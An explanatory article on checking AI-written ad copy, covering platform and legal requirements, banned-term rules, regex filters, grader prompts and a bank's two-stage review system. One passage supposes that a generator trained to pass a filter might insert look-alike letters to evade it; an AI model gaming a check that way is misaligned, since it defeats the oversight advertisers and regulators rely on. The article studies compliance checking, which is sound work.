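# Checking AI-generated advertising with fixed rules and model graders

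## What must a generated ad comply with?

Many online ads are short pieces of text, with a few headlines, a line or two of description and a link. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write these ads in very large volumes. A generated ad, one that a language model wrote, has to meet the same requirements as an ad from a human copywriter. Models write ads faster than anyone can read them, so advertisers and platforms rely on automatic checks. Some of these checks are fixed rules, which ordinary code applies. In others, a second language model, called the model grader, reads the ad and judges it against a written policy.

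The right check depends on the requirement, which can range from a character limit to the impression a sentence leaves on a reasonable reader.

### How a model writes an ad

Google's help page for advertisers, *About text customization in Search campaigns*, describes a setting that generates extra headlines and descriptions from the advertiser's web domain, landing page (the page a reader reaches by clicking), existing ads and keywords (the search phrases the advertiser wants to appear beside). The system takes some of this text from the titles and descriptions on the landing page, and a generative model writes the rest. In Google's example, the advertiser has supplied lines such as "The new Smart Phone 7", and the system adds "Trade-in offers available" and "Several colors to choose from". These additions are factual claims, so if the trade-in offer ends, that line is false until the system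 updates it. Google allows 48 hours for the update after the landing page changes.

According to Google's *About responsive search ads*, an advertiser can enter up to 15 headlines and 4 descriptions for one ad, and Google tries them in different combinations and orders, with up to three headlines in the usual position at the top. A full set yields 15 × 14 × 13 × 4 × 3 = 32,760 possible ads, counting only layouts with three headlines and two descriptions. Google's *Text customization frequently asked questions* states that generated lines do not count towards the limits, so the real number can be higher.

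Nobody has to approve a generated line before the public sees it. Google describes the lines as "eligible to serve when generated", and the advertiser can look them up in a report afterwards and remove the unsuitable ones. Google runs quality models over the text to check that it fits the landing page. The advertiser has to opt in to AI Max, Google's wider package of automation for search campaigns, but text generation is then on by default. Google's *About text customisation in search campaigns* announced that campaigns already using generated text would move to AI Max automatically from September 2026. *Risks of AI-generated creative*, from the trade publication MarTech, warns that an automated system connected to a product feed can repeat an unsupported claim across thousands of ads and pages, whereas a copywriter who makes one spoils a single description.

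### Four sources of requirements

The simplest requirements are the platform's format limits. A headline in a Google responsive search ad can have at most 30 characters and a description at most 90. Characters in Chinese, Japanese and Korean count double, so a headline can have at most 15 of them.

Platforms also have content policies, which restrict what an ad may promote and how. On 2 December 2024, a Google search ad for Phlo Clinic, a British telehealth service, carried the headline "Weight loss Injections", which Google's own tool had built automatically from the clinic's website. At 22 characters the phrase fits easily into a headline, but it promoted prescription-only medicines to the public. *Phlo Technologies Ltd*, a ruling by the UK's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), records that Google told the ASA the ad did not comply with Google's policies. Google's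 review process had not stopped the ad from appearing. Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* describes that process as AI modelled on human reviewers' decisions, with people handling the more nuanced cases.

Advertising law applies whatever the platform allows. In the UK, for example, an ad that shows a product and its price must normally give the total price, including every mandatory charge. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law there, accepts in *Unfair commercial practices* (2025) that a small format can excuse some missing details, but rarely a missing price. The total-price requirement does not apply to an ad that shows no price, so a generator that adds a price to make a headline more attractive can also create disclosure duties that the earlier version did not have.

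Finally, a generated ad must follow the advertiser's own brand rules. Google's *Use text guidelines with Performance Max and Search campaigns (beta)* gives "Don't imply our products are discounted" as an example instruction. A luxury brand might set this rule, which would exclude an ad for a genuine sale even if the ad complied with the law and the platform's policies.

### When is an ad misleading?

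The law is the hardest of the four to turn into a check, because an ad can mislead without containing a false sentence. In the United States, the standard comes from a policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983), which polices deceptive trade practices. The FTC treats an ad as deceptive if a statement, omission or practice in it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and if the point is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that the ad deceived anyone.

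An ad can make express claims, which it states outright, and implied claims, which readers infer. The FTC looks for implied claims in the whole document, including in how phrases are placed next to each other. For example, a generator might produce the headlines "Struggling with back pain?" and "The Orla office chair". Together they suggest that the chair relieves back pain, even though neither makes a medical claim on its own. A system that shuffles headlines will eventually pair them. If an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

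Omitting information is a violation when the ad would mislead without it. An ad can lawfully leave out many useful facts, so the test depends on what the ad claims.

All of this contributes to the ad's overall impression or, in a phrase the FTC quotes, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate text lower down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. Fine print may not correct it either. This matters especially for ads that software assembles from parts. Google guarantees to show a line only if the advertiser pins it to one of the first two headline positions or to the first description position, so a qualification in the second description may not appear.

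The FTC judges an ad aimed at a particular group by its effect on an ordinary member of that group. The same promise of a cure may therefore be deceptive in an ad aimed at terminally ill patients but not in one aimed at doctors, who would see through it.

An advertiser must also have evidence for its objective claims, which is called substantiation. The FTC (1984) requires a reasonable basis for both express and implied claims before the ad runs. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have at least the tests. If the ad mentions no particular level of support, the FTC weighs factors such as the consequences of a false claim, the cost of gathering evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable. Proof obtained later does not undo the violation, but the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case.

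A model can generate an ad claim that is true but still unlawful because nobody at the company held evidence for it on the day the ad ran. Checking the claim against the landing page does not help much, because a match shows only that the company has made the claim before.

The FTC generally makes an exception for puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and for subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell. Whether a phrase counts as puffery depends on context. One seller argued that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the seller's other inflated claims would lead people to give the phrase some credence.

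British law has similar requirements. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose provisions on unfair practices have applied since 6 April 2025, traders must not give false information, deceive through overall presentation or leave out material facts if doing so is likely to lead the average consumer to take a different "transactional decision". One of the CMA's examples is a pop-up announcing that ten people have bought a product in the past five minutes. The number is correct, but stocks are high and there is no reason to hurry. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice can also mislead "even if the information is factually correct".

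The CMA counts the choice to click through on a website as a transactional decision. A search ad that misleads someone into clicking can therefore break the law, whatever the landing page explains. The CMA also warns that it or a court may find a factual claim false merely because the trader cannot produce evidence for it.

### China's banned superlatives

China has a rule that looks much easier for software to check. Article 9(3) of its Advertising Law prohibits "national-level", "highest-level", "best" and other terms with the same or a similar meaning. Covington's *SAMR Issues Guideline on Absolute Terms in Advertisements* (2023) explains that the ban covers all advertisements in the Chinese market, not only those for sensitive products such as food and drugs. "The best coffee in town" is probably allowed in the United States as puffery, but in China the word "best" is itself prohibited,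 and a program can search for it.

A bare word list rejects absolute terms even where they are exempt. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the national market regulator, set out the exemptions in its enforcement guide on absolute terms, *广告绝对化用语执法指南* (2023). A company may compare its own products with each other, so "our best camera yet" can be lawful. It may use a superlative in advice on storage or use, in a registered trademark, or in the name of a state-recognised award. It may also report a sales ranking within a stated time and place if it can prove the ranking.

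*去话术滤镜，反营销内卷*, a law firm's commentary (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026), describes sellers who used the last exemption to claim first place among, for instance, Android phones priced between 3,000 and 3,500 yuan on one shopping platform during one sales festival. SAMR responded on 3 June 2026 with new guidelines on data and quotations in ads, which Mok (2026) summarised in English in *Guidelines for Law Enforcement Relating to Cited Content in Advertisements*. Under Article 13, a "number one" claim loses the exemption if it covers a territory smaller than a province, a product category narrower than the official industry classification, or a product with no dedicated national or industry standard. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim to top sales in "A2 β-casein fresh milk", which fails because the narrowest official class is liquid milk. Code could still apply this rule, but it would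 need the classification table as well as the ad.

The list also doesn't replace the broader question of what readers take away from an ad. Li and colleagues argue, on grounds the FTC would recognise, that these invented categories were already unlawful because a true but selective fact gave people a false idea of the product's standing.

### Who answers for the ad?

The advertiser is responsible for a generated ad's compliance, and regulators have been consistent about this. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) states that a business is as responsible for what its AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. One of the worked examples is an AI agent running a marketing campaign. The CMA expects someone with appropriate experience to review such a campaign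 regularly, which is a lighter duty than reading every ad before it appears.

The ASA had already applied the principle to Phlo Clinic. Phlo explained that Google's tool had generated the wording from a user's search term and that the result was inadvertent, but the ASA upheld the case against it. The ruling was one of a batch on weight-loss injections that Marketing Beat's *ASA investigates series of weight loss drug ads* (2025) reported in July. The outcome did not depend on whether a language model or an older kind of template produced the headline. The ASA's advice page *AI and Deepfakes* cites a further ruling, against Stripe & Stare, in which the advertiser remained primarily responsible for an ad that Google's automated tools produced.

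The law firm RPC describes what may be the most extreme application of this principle in *ASA rules against brand for an ad it had never seen*. The ASA held Golden Vape, an e-cigarette seller, responsible for a Google ad that a third-party site had generated from the company's eBay listing. Golden Vape said it had never advertised on Google.

Under Article 17 of China's June 2026 guidelines, data and conclusions that an advertiser produces with AI count as the advertiser's own evidence, and the advertiser must prove they are true, accurate and lawful.

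### Two kinds of check and their errors

A fixed rule is a check that ordinary code runs and that always gives the same result for the same text and data. Examples include counting characters and searching a headline for a banned superlative. Google lets advertisers set such rules as "term exclusions", with up to 25 exact words or phrases per campaign. Google acknowledges that excluding the English word "Cheap" does not exclude its Japanese equivalent, and that excluding "$" does not stop the system from writing "Shoes for less than $50".

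A model grader is a language model that receives an ad and a written policy and returns a score or a verdict. Because the policy is in ordinary language, it can cover an implied claim or an overall impression, which no list of words can capture. Google's "messaging restrictions" are similar, but they guide the writing of ads as well as filter them. Google's *TextGuidelines*, a page for software developers, defines them as freeform instructions applied through "LLM inference", which means running a large language model. A restriction written in English also applies to German and Dutch ads. Google warns that a poorly worded restriction can remove many good lines. A combined checker applies both fixed rules and a model grader to the same ads.

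A check on any of these can fail in two ways. It can pass an ad that breaks policy (a missed violation) or reject an acceptable ad (a false rejection). The table uses invented counts for 10,000 generated ads.

| | Check rejects | Check accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad breaks policy | 180 | 20 (missed violations) | 200 |
| Ad is acceptable | 490 (false rejections) | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

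The base rate is the share of generated ads that break policy before any check, here 200 in 10,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of policy-breaking ads that the check rejects, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of rejected ads that break policy, here 180 of 670, or about 27%. The check wrongly rejects only 5% of acceptable ads, but nearly three-quarters of the ads it rejects are acceptable because the base rate is so low. If 20% of the ads broke policy and the check had the same error rates, it would reject 1,800 bad ads and 400 good ones, and precision would rise to 82%. Accuracy alone is misleading here, since a check that accepted every ad in the table would be 98% accurate without catching any violations.

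To fill in such a table, someone has to know which ads really break policy. This is easy to determine for a character limit but may be harder for a misleading impression. The FTC noted in 1984 that its own commissioners disagreed about how to interpret advertising claims.

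## What can fixed rules check?

A fixed rule can fully check any requirement that depends only on the characters in the ad, or on those characters and a record the code can look up. A length limit is the clearest example. Such a rule takes almost no compute to run.

### Character limits

In pseudocode, the rule for a Google headline is `width(headline) <= 30`. The function `width` counts an ordinary character as 1 and a double-width character as 2. "Tokyo 旅行" ("Tokyo travel") has eight characters, including the space, but a width of ten.

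The function has to measure the width of each character separately. Microsoft's *Update to the maximum character limit check for Expanded Text Ads* describes an older check that based character width on the language of the ad group, a set of ads that share keywords. The check therefore counted a Chinese word in an English ad at half its proper width and accepted text that was too long. Microsoft announced a fix.

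Some headlines are not final until somebody searches. An advertiser can write `Buy {KeyWord:Chocolate}`, and Google replaces the part in braces with the keyword that triggered the ad, or with the default word, "Chocolate", if the keyword is too long. Google's *About keyword insertion for your ad text* gives "gourmet chocolate truffles" as a keyword that doesn't fit. But "Buy Gourmet Chocolate Truffles" has exactly 30 characters, which is the current limit, so the example probably dates from when the limit was shorter. "Shop Gourmet Chocolate Truffles" would be one character too long.

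A check that counts the raw template gets the wrong answer because it includes the braces and the code. It should fill in every possible keyword first and then run all the rules on each result:

`for k in keywords + [default]: check(fill(template, k))`

This matters for banned terms as well as length, because Google expects advertisers to make sure the ad still complies with policy after insertion.

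A headline that passes a character count may still not appear in full. Google warns that text with many wide letters, such as "m", can be too wide for some browser windows, and that it sometimes shortens text with an ellipsis.

### Why code should do the counting

Software converts text into tokens, which are chunks of text with numeric IDs, and a language model receives only the IDs. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes between four and nine tokens, depending on the model. The word has 28 letters, but a model can only get that number by learning how many letters each token stands for and adding them up.

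Models have been poor at counting characters. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) asked 11 models to count Chinese characters without worked examples or prompted reasoning. They were right 99% of the time for one character and 10% of the time for ten. Tokens may be only part of the reason, since *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a word's length in characters predicted failure on spelling tasks better than its number of tokens did. *TASE* (2025) found one model that had largely overcome the weakness. Newer models have probably improved further, especially those that can run a small program to count. But if code is doing the counting anyway, it is simpler to put the code in the checker.

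The same problem affects ad writing. In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025) at Amazon tried various prompts, but most headlines from their first attempts exceeded 30 characters. More than half of the search keywords were over 15 characters long, which left little room for anything else. In *Talk Structurally, Act Hierarchically*, Wang, Moriyama and colleagues (2025) at Sony generated Japanese ad headlines and found that 16% of those from GPT-4o alone were too long. A system of several model agents that evaluated and revised the headlines reduced this to 4%. A correct character count just before publication would stop the remaining 4%.

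*CAVEWOMAN* (2026) shows the difference between requesting a length limit and enforcing one. It prompted models to use at most 15 tokens and used software to stop them at 20. About 99% of the outputs went over 15, and the average length was 19.8, so most must have run until the software cut them off. Cutting a headline at character 30 would be just as reliable, but it could leave half a word, so rejecting headlines that are too long is safer.

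### Required wording, style and duplicates

Suppose every ad for a betting site must contain "18+ only". The simplest rule is `"18+ only" in ad`, but Google may leave out the line with the notice unless the advertiser pins it to a guaranteed position. If the advertiser pins several lines to the same position, Google shows only one of them at a time, so the rule has to test them all:

`all("18+ only" in line for line in pinned["Description 1"])`

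In Python and some other languages, `all` returns true for an empty list, so the code must also check that the list contains at least one line. Otherwise, an ad without any pinned text will pass.

Other wording is required only in some ads, as in `if has_price(ad): require("incl. VAT")`. These rules can check that the words are present, but not that a reader will notice them or that the rest of the ad is consistent with them.

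Style rules are also easy to write as patterns. Google's *Punctuation and Symbols* prohibits text such as "flowers!!", "f1owers" and "fl@wers", and Google's *Editorial* prohibits phone numbers in ad text. The patterns in the table are regular expressions, a compact notation for text searches. For example, `[A-Z]{4,}` matches at least four capital letters in a row, and `\b` marks the edge of a word.

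| Pattern | Text it should reject | Acceptable text it also rejects |
|---|---|---|
| `[!?]{2,}` | "flowers!!" | Tickets for the band "!!!" |
| `\b[A-Z]{4,}\b` | "FLOWERS" | "ASAP", or the coupon code "WELCOME" |
| `[a-z][A-Z]` | "FlOwErS" | "iPhone" |
| `[A-Za-z][0-9@][A-Za-z]` | "f1owers", "fl@wers" | "B2B" |
| `\d{3}[ -]\d{4}` | "Call 555-0123" | "Spare part 310-4452" |

Google can approve unusual capitals in coupon codes, common abbreviations and brand names, and an asterisk in a star rating such as "5* hotel", but the advertiser must request a review. An advertiser's own checker therefore needs a list of exceptions and someone to maintain it.

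Google's *Repetition* prohibits repeated words or phrases within one asset (a headline, description or other component of an ad) or between assets in the same account. To find duplicates, code can convert two lines to lower case, remove the punctuation and check whether they match. To find near-duplicates, it can divide the number of distinct words the lines share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and reject the pair if the result is above, say, 0.6.

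"Free returns in 30 days" and "Free returns in 60 days" share four of six distinct words, or 67%. A rule that checks word overlap rejects them as duplicates, but the problem is that they contradict each other. The same rule passes "Free returns for a month" and "Send it back at no cost" because they share no words, even though both offer free returns.

### Prices and approved claims

A price rule compares the ad with the product record:

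`all(p == record.price for p in find_prices(ad))`

For a product that costs £49, the pattern correctly rejects "Now £39". It also rejects "Now £49, was £79" and "Save £30", even if both are true. To avoid this, the code has to identify what each number refers to. Checking "Save £30" requires the old price as well as the new one, while the figure in "Free delivery over £50" doesn't refer to the product's price. The pattern will also miss "half price" and "under fifty pounds" because they contain no figures.

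A more reliable method is to have the model write `{price}` and let code insert the number from the record. The number will then be right as long as the record is right and up to date. For UK ads, the record should hold the total price.

A list of approved claims works in the opposite way from a list of banned terms. It rejects everything that nobody has approved:

`all(claim in approved for claim in claims(ad))`

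The difficult part is the function `claims`, which has to divide ordinary prose into separate claims. *Design Your Ad* (2026) shows why exact matching is awkward. The list of selling points for one product for schoolchildren included "Smart Eye Care Mode". Human reviewers, not code, rejected a generated ad that mentioned "Blue Light Protection", which was not on the list. The two phrases might describe the same feature, but only someone who knows the product could tell.

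Another ad, for baby rice crackers, copied the phrases on its list word for word. An exact-match rule would have accepted it, but the reviewers rejected it because it was hard to read. An advertiser can avoid this problem by approving whole sentences that people have written, but that leaves the model little to write. A fixed rule is not enough to match claims by their meaning.

### Hardening a list of banned terms

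If a health retailer must not claim to cure anything, the simplest rule is to reject any ad that contains "cure" (`"cure" in ad`), but this also rejects ads containing "secure" or "manicure". *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), which counted brand names in chatbot answers, had the same problem when a search for "ey" matched "they" and "journey". With word boundaries, the rule `\bcure\b` avoids these false matches but misses "cures". Developers can add further steps, each of which catches more violations but may also reject more acceptable ads.

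| Step | What it newly catches | What it may wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore upper and lower case | "CURE" | Tickets for The Cure |
| Delete spaces and punctuation | "c u r e", "c.u.r.e" | "Basic urea cream" |
| Convert look-alike characters | "cure" with a Cyrillic "c" | "Bum bag", if "burn" is also on the list |
| Add word forms | "cures", "cured", "curing" | "Cured ham" |

The second step, deleting the spaces, is the clumsiest. It turns "Basic urea cream" into "basicureacream", which contains "cure". It also removes the word boundaries, so "secure" matches again. The pattern `\bc\W*u\W*r\W*e\b` is better because it allows punctuation and spaces between the letters but still requires a word boundary at each end.

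Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes a method for detecting look-alike characters. It separates accents from letters, deletes certain invisible characters and replaces each remaining character with a standard equivalent, which produces the text's "skeleton". Two pieces of text count as confusable if they have the same skeleton, so "paypal" written with Cyrillic letters matches the ordinary Latin spelling. A rule that searches ads for banned terms has to convert both the ads and the terms this way.

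According to the standard, the test can be "overly inclusive". For example, it turns the digit 1 into a lower-case L, so a rule that checks prices has to use the original text. The developer paultendo notes in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two* that the table also turns "m" into "rn", which gives "bum" and "burn" the same skeleton. The chat server Ergo leaves out this conversion to reduce false matches.

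This step may not help much with generated ads. People use look-alike letters to evade filters, but a language model is unlikely to put a Cyrillic letter in an English headline unless its training rewards it for passing the check. Word forms matter more, because a model will write "cures" and "cured" in ordinary copy.

Using the product record can prevent some of the false rejections. If the code applies the ban only where `category == "supplements"`, the retailer can advertise cured ham, as long as the ham is in the right category.

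### What word matching misses

Banning a term blocks true statements along with false ones. *How to create effective AI Max text guidelines* (2026), a blog post from the software vendor Adalysis, reports that Google's generator called a trademark specialist a USPTO lawyer. The claim was false because the USPTO is a government agency, the United States Patent and Trademark Office. The advertiser banned the term "USPTO". The ban also blocks "We file your USPTO application", which may be true and useful, and it would not stop the generator from writing "Patent Office lawyer".

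Paraphrase is the most obvious gap. At Tencent, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *R^3*, built a system that rewrites rejected video ads. Their instructions to the model warn about synonym swaps, such as changing "No.1" to "First Choice", that still break the rules. They sorted violations into four types:

- Superlative claims, such as "We are the No.1 education app in the market", usually contain a word that a list can include.
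- Absolute claims are harder. "Essential for every woman" is one of their examples, and neither "essential" nor "every" is a sensible word to ban.
- Quantitative claims, such as a number of students who passed an exam, are easy to find by looking for digits. Checking them requires evidence.
- Misleading exaggeration has no fixed vocabulary. "Use this cream and look 20 years younger instantly" consists entirely of ordinary words.

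After a model rewrote the ads, 98.9% of those with superlatives complied with Tencent's policy, compared with 76.2% of those with misleading exaggeration. These figures measure correction, so they are only indirect evidence about word lists, but they are consistent with the idea that a violation is easier to handle when it is a single word.

Negation and quotation both cause errors for a rule that bans the word "cure". The rule rejects "No app can cure insomnia", even though the sentence denies the claim. A developer might exempt sentences with "no" or "not" near the banned word, but then "Why not cure your insomnia tonight?" would pass. The rule also gives the same result for a bookshop's ad for a novel with "cure" in the title, which need not make a medical claim, and a customer's quoted comment, "It cured my back pain", which may well make one.

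A list also works in only one language, and translating the words is not enough because the matching has to change too. In German, a search for "best" without word boundaries rejects "Jetzt bestellen" ("Order now"), but with boundaries it misses "Bestpreis" ("best price"). Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a search for 第一 ("number one") also matches 第一次 ("the first time").

A word list can't catch an implied claim unless the developer foresees the combination of wording and product that implies it. For example, banning "back pain" in the furniture category would block the headline "Struggling with back pain?" in an ad for an office chair, but not "Sore after a day at your desk?"

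### How well do term lists perform?

Nobody appears to have published the precision and recall of a banned-term list on generated ads. Measurements from related tasks vary widely.

Fixed rules work best on brand names. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* added word boundaries and rules about capitals and context to its matcher, which then had 100% precision on 300 sampled matches and 98.6% recall, finding 278 of 282 mentions. Two language models supplied the correct answers for this test. The same matcher failed on 14 of 20 sentences written to defeat it. A rule against naming competitors might work about as well in ordinary ads, since a company's name has few variants, but a rule against medical claims would probably do worse.

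Word lists are bad at recognising a style of writing. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) looked for ads hidden in chatbot answers. A list of positive and exaggerated words from an existing dictionary did worse than random guessing. A list of the 200 words most informative about whether a training text was an ad did better than the first list, but worse than every other method they tried.

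One of those methods, a statistical classifier called a random forest, used only which words each sentence contained. It found 91% of the ads in the original test set, but 43% when newer models wrote the ads and were told to promote the product subtly with rational arguments. The best language-based classifier found 99% of those later ads. The task was to detect advertising of any kind, lawful or not, but the result suggests that a word-based check can miss many more ads when the advertiser changes the generator or its prompt.

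*Ads for Agents* (2026) found a similar result for web addresses. It tested EasyList, a list that web ad blockers use, on ads in the data that online tools return to AI agents. The list matched only 292 of 6,499 ad links, or 4.5%. Many of the links led to sites that also carried ordinary content. As with banning "USPTO", the list could not have blocked those links without blocking ordinary content too.

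Amazon's data gives some idea of how much a perfect term list could catch. Liu and colleagues had people review 150,000 generated ads, and the reviewers rejected 2.79%. The most common reasons were that the ad was not relevant to the search (49% of rejections) or was too specific (22%). Another 14% made excessive claims, and 7% mentioned sales. Of these problems, only mentions of sales depend mainly on vocabulary, though a list would also catch some excessive claims. Amazon's reviewers applied marketing standards as well as policy, so a list could catch a larger share of rejected ads at a company whose main concern is a legal ban on particular words.

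## How does a model grade an ad?

To grade an ad with a model, a program puts the policy, the ad and facts about the product into a prompt and sends it to a language model. Ordinary code then converts the model's answer into a decision to accept or reject the ad. The model can catch implied claims that a word list misses, but it can also misjudge an easy case or give a different verdict on the same ad the next day.

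### One grading call

Suppose a furniture retailer bans medical claims. Its prompt for an office chair might look like this:

```
POLICY: Ads must not claim or imply that furniture relieves pain
or treats a medical condition. Claims about comfort are allowed.

PRODUCT: Orla office chair. Mesh back, adjustable height.

EXAMPLES: "A chair you'll love sitting in" - no violation
          "Say goodbye to sciatica" - violation

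AD: Sore after a day at your desk? | The Orla office chair

Explain what a reasonable reader would take the ad to claim.
Then decide. Return only JSON with two fields:
"reason" (text) and "violation" (true or false).
```

JSON is a format for labelled data. If the model returns `{"reason": "Implies the chair relieves soreness", "violation": true}`, the program reads the `violation` field and rejects the ad.

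A longer policy text does not always make the grader better. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025) asked small models to identify the ads among 1,143 Instagram posts, with labels such as "#ad" removed. GPT-5 nano found 91% of the ads when given only the names of the Dutch advertising codes. When given the full codes and the official notes, it found 86%, and its precision rose by only one point, to 95%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's results hardly changed.

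Product context can matter more than the policy's length, because the same phrase may be harmless from one advertiser but harmful from another. *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (Wallace, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt that combines a profile of each advertiser, built from its ads, web domain and targeting, with the policy on content unsuitable for families and examples of what that policy does and doesn't cover. The Google team wanted to clear good advertisers whom older classifiers had flagged too often. They tested the prompt on advertisers they had labelled by hand, sorted the wrong answers by type of error, and tightened the part of the prompt responsible. After two rounds, the model classified about 95% of a small sample correctly.

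Adding worked examples to the prompt does not always help a model grade ads. *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,833 Chinese product texts about weight loss, height growth, supplements and similar goods, which experts labelled under rules based on Chinese advertising law. Adding the same examples to every prompt helped some models and hurt others, mostly by less than three percentage points. Accuracy improved more reliably when each prompt included the text from a labelled collection that was most similar to the one being graded.

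The order of the output fields also matters, because a language model writes in order and an explanation can only influence a verdict that comes after it. In the grading prompt from *Interactor* (2026), a study of ad descriptions for search engines, the "Pass" or "Fail" on whether the ad matches the landing page comes before the reason. Unless the model reasons before it starts the JSON, it writes the reason to justify a verdict it has already given.

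Having a model reason before it gives a verdict does not necessarily improve its grading either. Xu and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off, and the scores barely changed. A model can also reach the right verdict but explain it poorly. In the Instagram study, legally trained assistants checked the explanations and often found that the model cited no rule (29%) or cited one unclearly (21%).

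Finally, the code must be able to parse the grader's answer. A model may add a sentence before the JSON or reach its output limit before finishing it. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) therefore screened candidate graders for readable output first. Only those that passed were tested for correct verdicts, and then for stability across prompts.

### One score or many questions

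The simplest grader returns one overall score, say from 0 to 10, and code compares it with a threshold. But a score of 6 does not show whether the ad made a medical claim or just had a clumsy headline. A grader can instead answer a separate yes/no question for each requirement. *Interactor* grades the ad's match with the landing page separately from its language quality, and passes the language only if the ad has none of five listed faults.

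*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack et al., 2026) measured how much separate questions can help. The researchers took 126 rulings by the UK's ASA and had image models create ads showing each violation, along with near-identical ads that complied. Gemma 4 26B, a mid-sized model, had an F1 score of 57% when it was given the rules and gave a direct verdict. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are.) The researchers' system, which split each rule into small factual questions and combined the answers with code, had an F1 score of 75%.

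One of their examples is an online casino ad with a cartoon mascot. Since 2022 the UK code has prohibited gambling ads with a strong appeal to under-18s, with an exception that depends on the precautions the advertiser takes. As code, the rule is roughly:

`violation = (mascot_appeals or text_appeals or whole_ad_appeals) and not precautions_taken`

The earlier rule tested whether the ad appealed more to children than to adults. The mascot passed that version and failed the new one. To change the rule, the researchers only had to recompile it, without retraining a model.

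The system also used separate tools to detect objects and read text in the images, so splitting the rules does not account for all of the 18-point gain. Splitting alone may not help. A rival method also checked separate preconditions but did not preserve the logic connecting them, and it scored 44%, worse than the direct verdict.

Each separate question also adds a chance of rejecting an acceptable ad. If an ad must pass *k* independent checks, and each wrongly rejects a share *f* of acceptable ads, then a share 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k* of acceptable ads will fail at least one. With 20 questions and a 2% error rate on each, that share is 33%. It is therefore better to leave questions that rarely apply out of the prompt.

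It also helps if the categories do not overlap. Xu and colleagues first gave each model only the rules for the product's own category, and GPT-4.1 chose exactly the right labels for 32% of texts. They then put the rules for all six categories in one much longer prompt and merged the ones that overlapped, and GPT-4.1's score rose to 54%. The merging probably explains the improvement, since a supplement ad that promises weight loss no longer fitted two labels.

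### Capital One's two-stage reviewer

A bank may have hundreds of marketing requirements, most of them irrelevant to any one ad. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes a system built at Capital One, a US bank. The system retrieves the requirements likely to apply, then checks the text against each of them.

The researchers had 680 marketing emails and 460 requirements, which they had summarised to an average of 176 words. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. The system ranks the requirements by their similarity to the email and keeps the top *k*. The researchers chose the smallest *k* that retrieved at least 80% of the relevant requirements for at least 80% of the emails. This was 88 with an off-the-shelf embedding model and 50 after they trained the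 model on their own data. Keeping only 50 of the 460 requirements removes 89% of the calls to the grader. On average, those 50 included 89% of the relevant requirements.

That recall figure may be too high. The researchers used a larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to decide which requirements were relevant to each email, but they gave it only the 100 that the off-the-shelf embedding model had ranked highest. The answer key therefore left out any relevant requirement ranked lower, and missing one did not reduce the system's measured recall.

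In the second stage, a small model receives the text and one requirement. It writes its reasoning and then "True" for a violation or "False" for none. One example requirement in the paper is that an ad for a bank account must disclose all fees and, if it waives a fee for a promotional period, the date the fee will take effect. The ad offers "no monthly maintenance fees for the first six months", so the model has to work out that a fee will start in month seven and look for the date in the disclosures.

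The best model was very small by current standards, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model). The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and receives higher rewards for better ones. The most successful reward gave credit for the right format and for reasoning that shared phrases with a reference explanation. Adding credit for the correct verdict made the results worse, perhaps because a single true-or-false signal carries less information than a paragraph.

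On a test set with 2,162 violations and 2,162 compliant pairs of text and requirement, this model reached 66.5% accuracy, 64% precision and 74% recall. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy. A version with 1 billion parameters labeled nearly every pair a violation, so it had 92% recall but only 50% accuracy.

By these figures, the 3-billion-parameter model rejected about 41% of the compliant pairs. The emails in the retrieval test had about ten relevant requirements each. If the errors were independent, a fully compliant email would have a 0.59^10 chance of passing all ten checks, or about 0.5%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the chance would be higher, but few compliant emails would pass. The system would also miss about a third of violations, because it catches one only if the first stage retrieves the requirement and the second stage applies it correctly, for a combined recall of about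 0.89 × 0.74 = 66%.

This is harder to interpret because the paper's program recorded any answer it could not read as "False", meaning no violation. About 5.5% of the best model's answers did not follow the required format. If all of those were unreadable and spread evenly over the test set, about 118 violations passed without a verdict, a fifth of those the model missed. On the compliant half of the test, the same default counts an unreadable answer as correct. In a live system, it would publish unchecked ads. It is safer to repeat the call and, if that fails too, hold the ad for a person to review.

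The test data are also artificial. A language model rewrote compliant texts to break a requirement, changing as little as possible, and later rewrote them again to remove the violation. The researchers kept only the texts that a model confirmed as violating or compliant. The closely matched pairs are a demanding test, but the filtering leaves out every violation that the larger model could not recognise. The results therefore measure how well a small model agrees with a larger one, and a compliance lawyer might disagree with both. Purpura and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how well the synthetic data represent real marketing, and they intend the tool to be used under human supervision.

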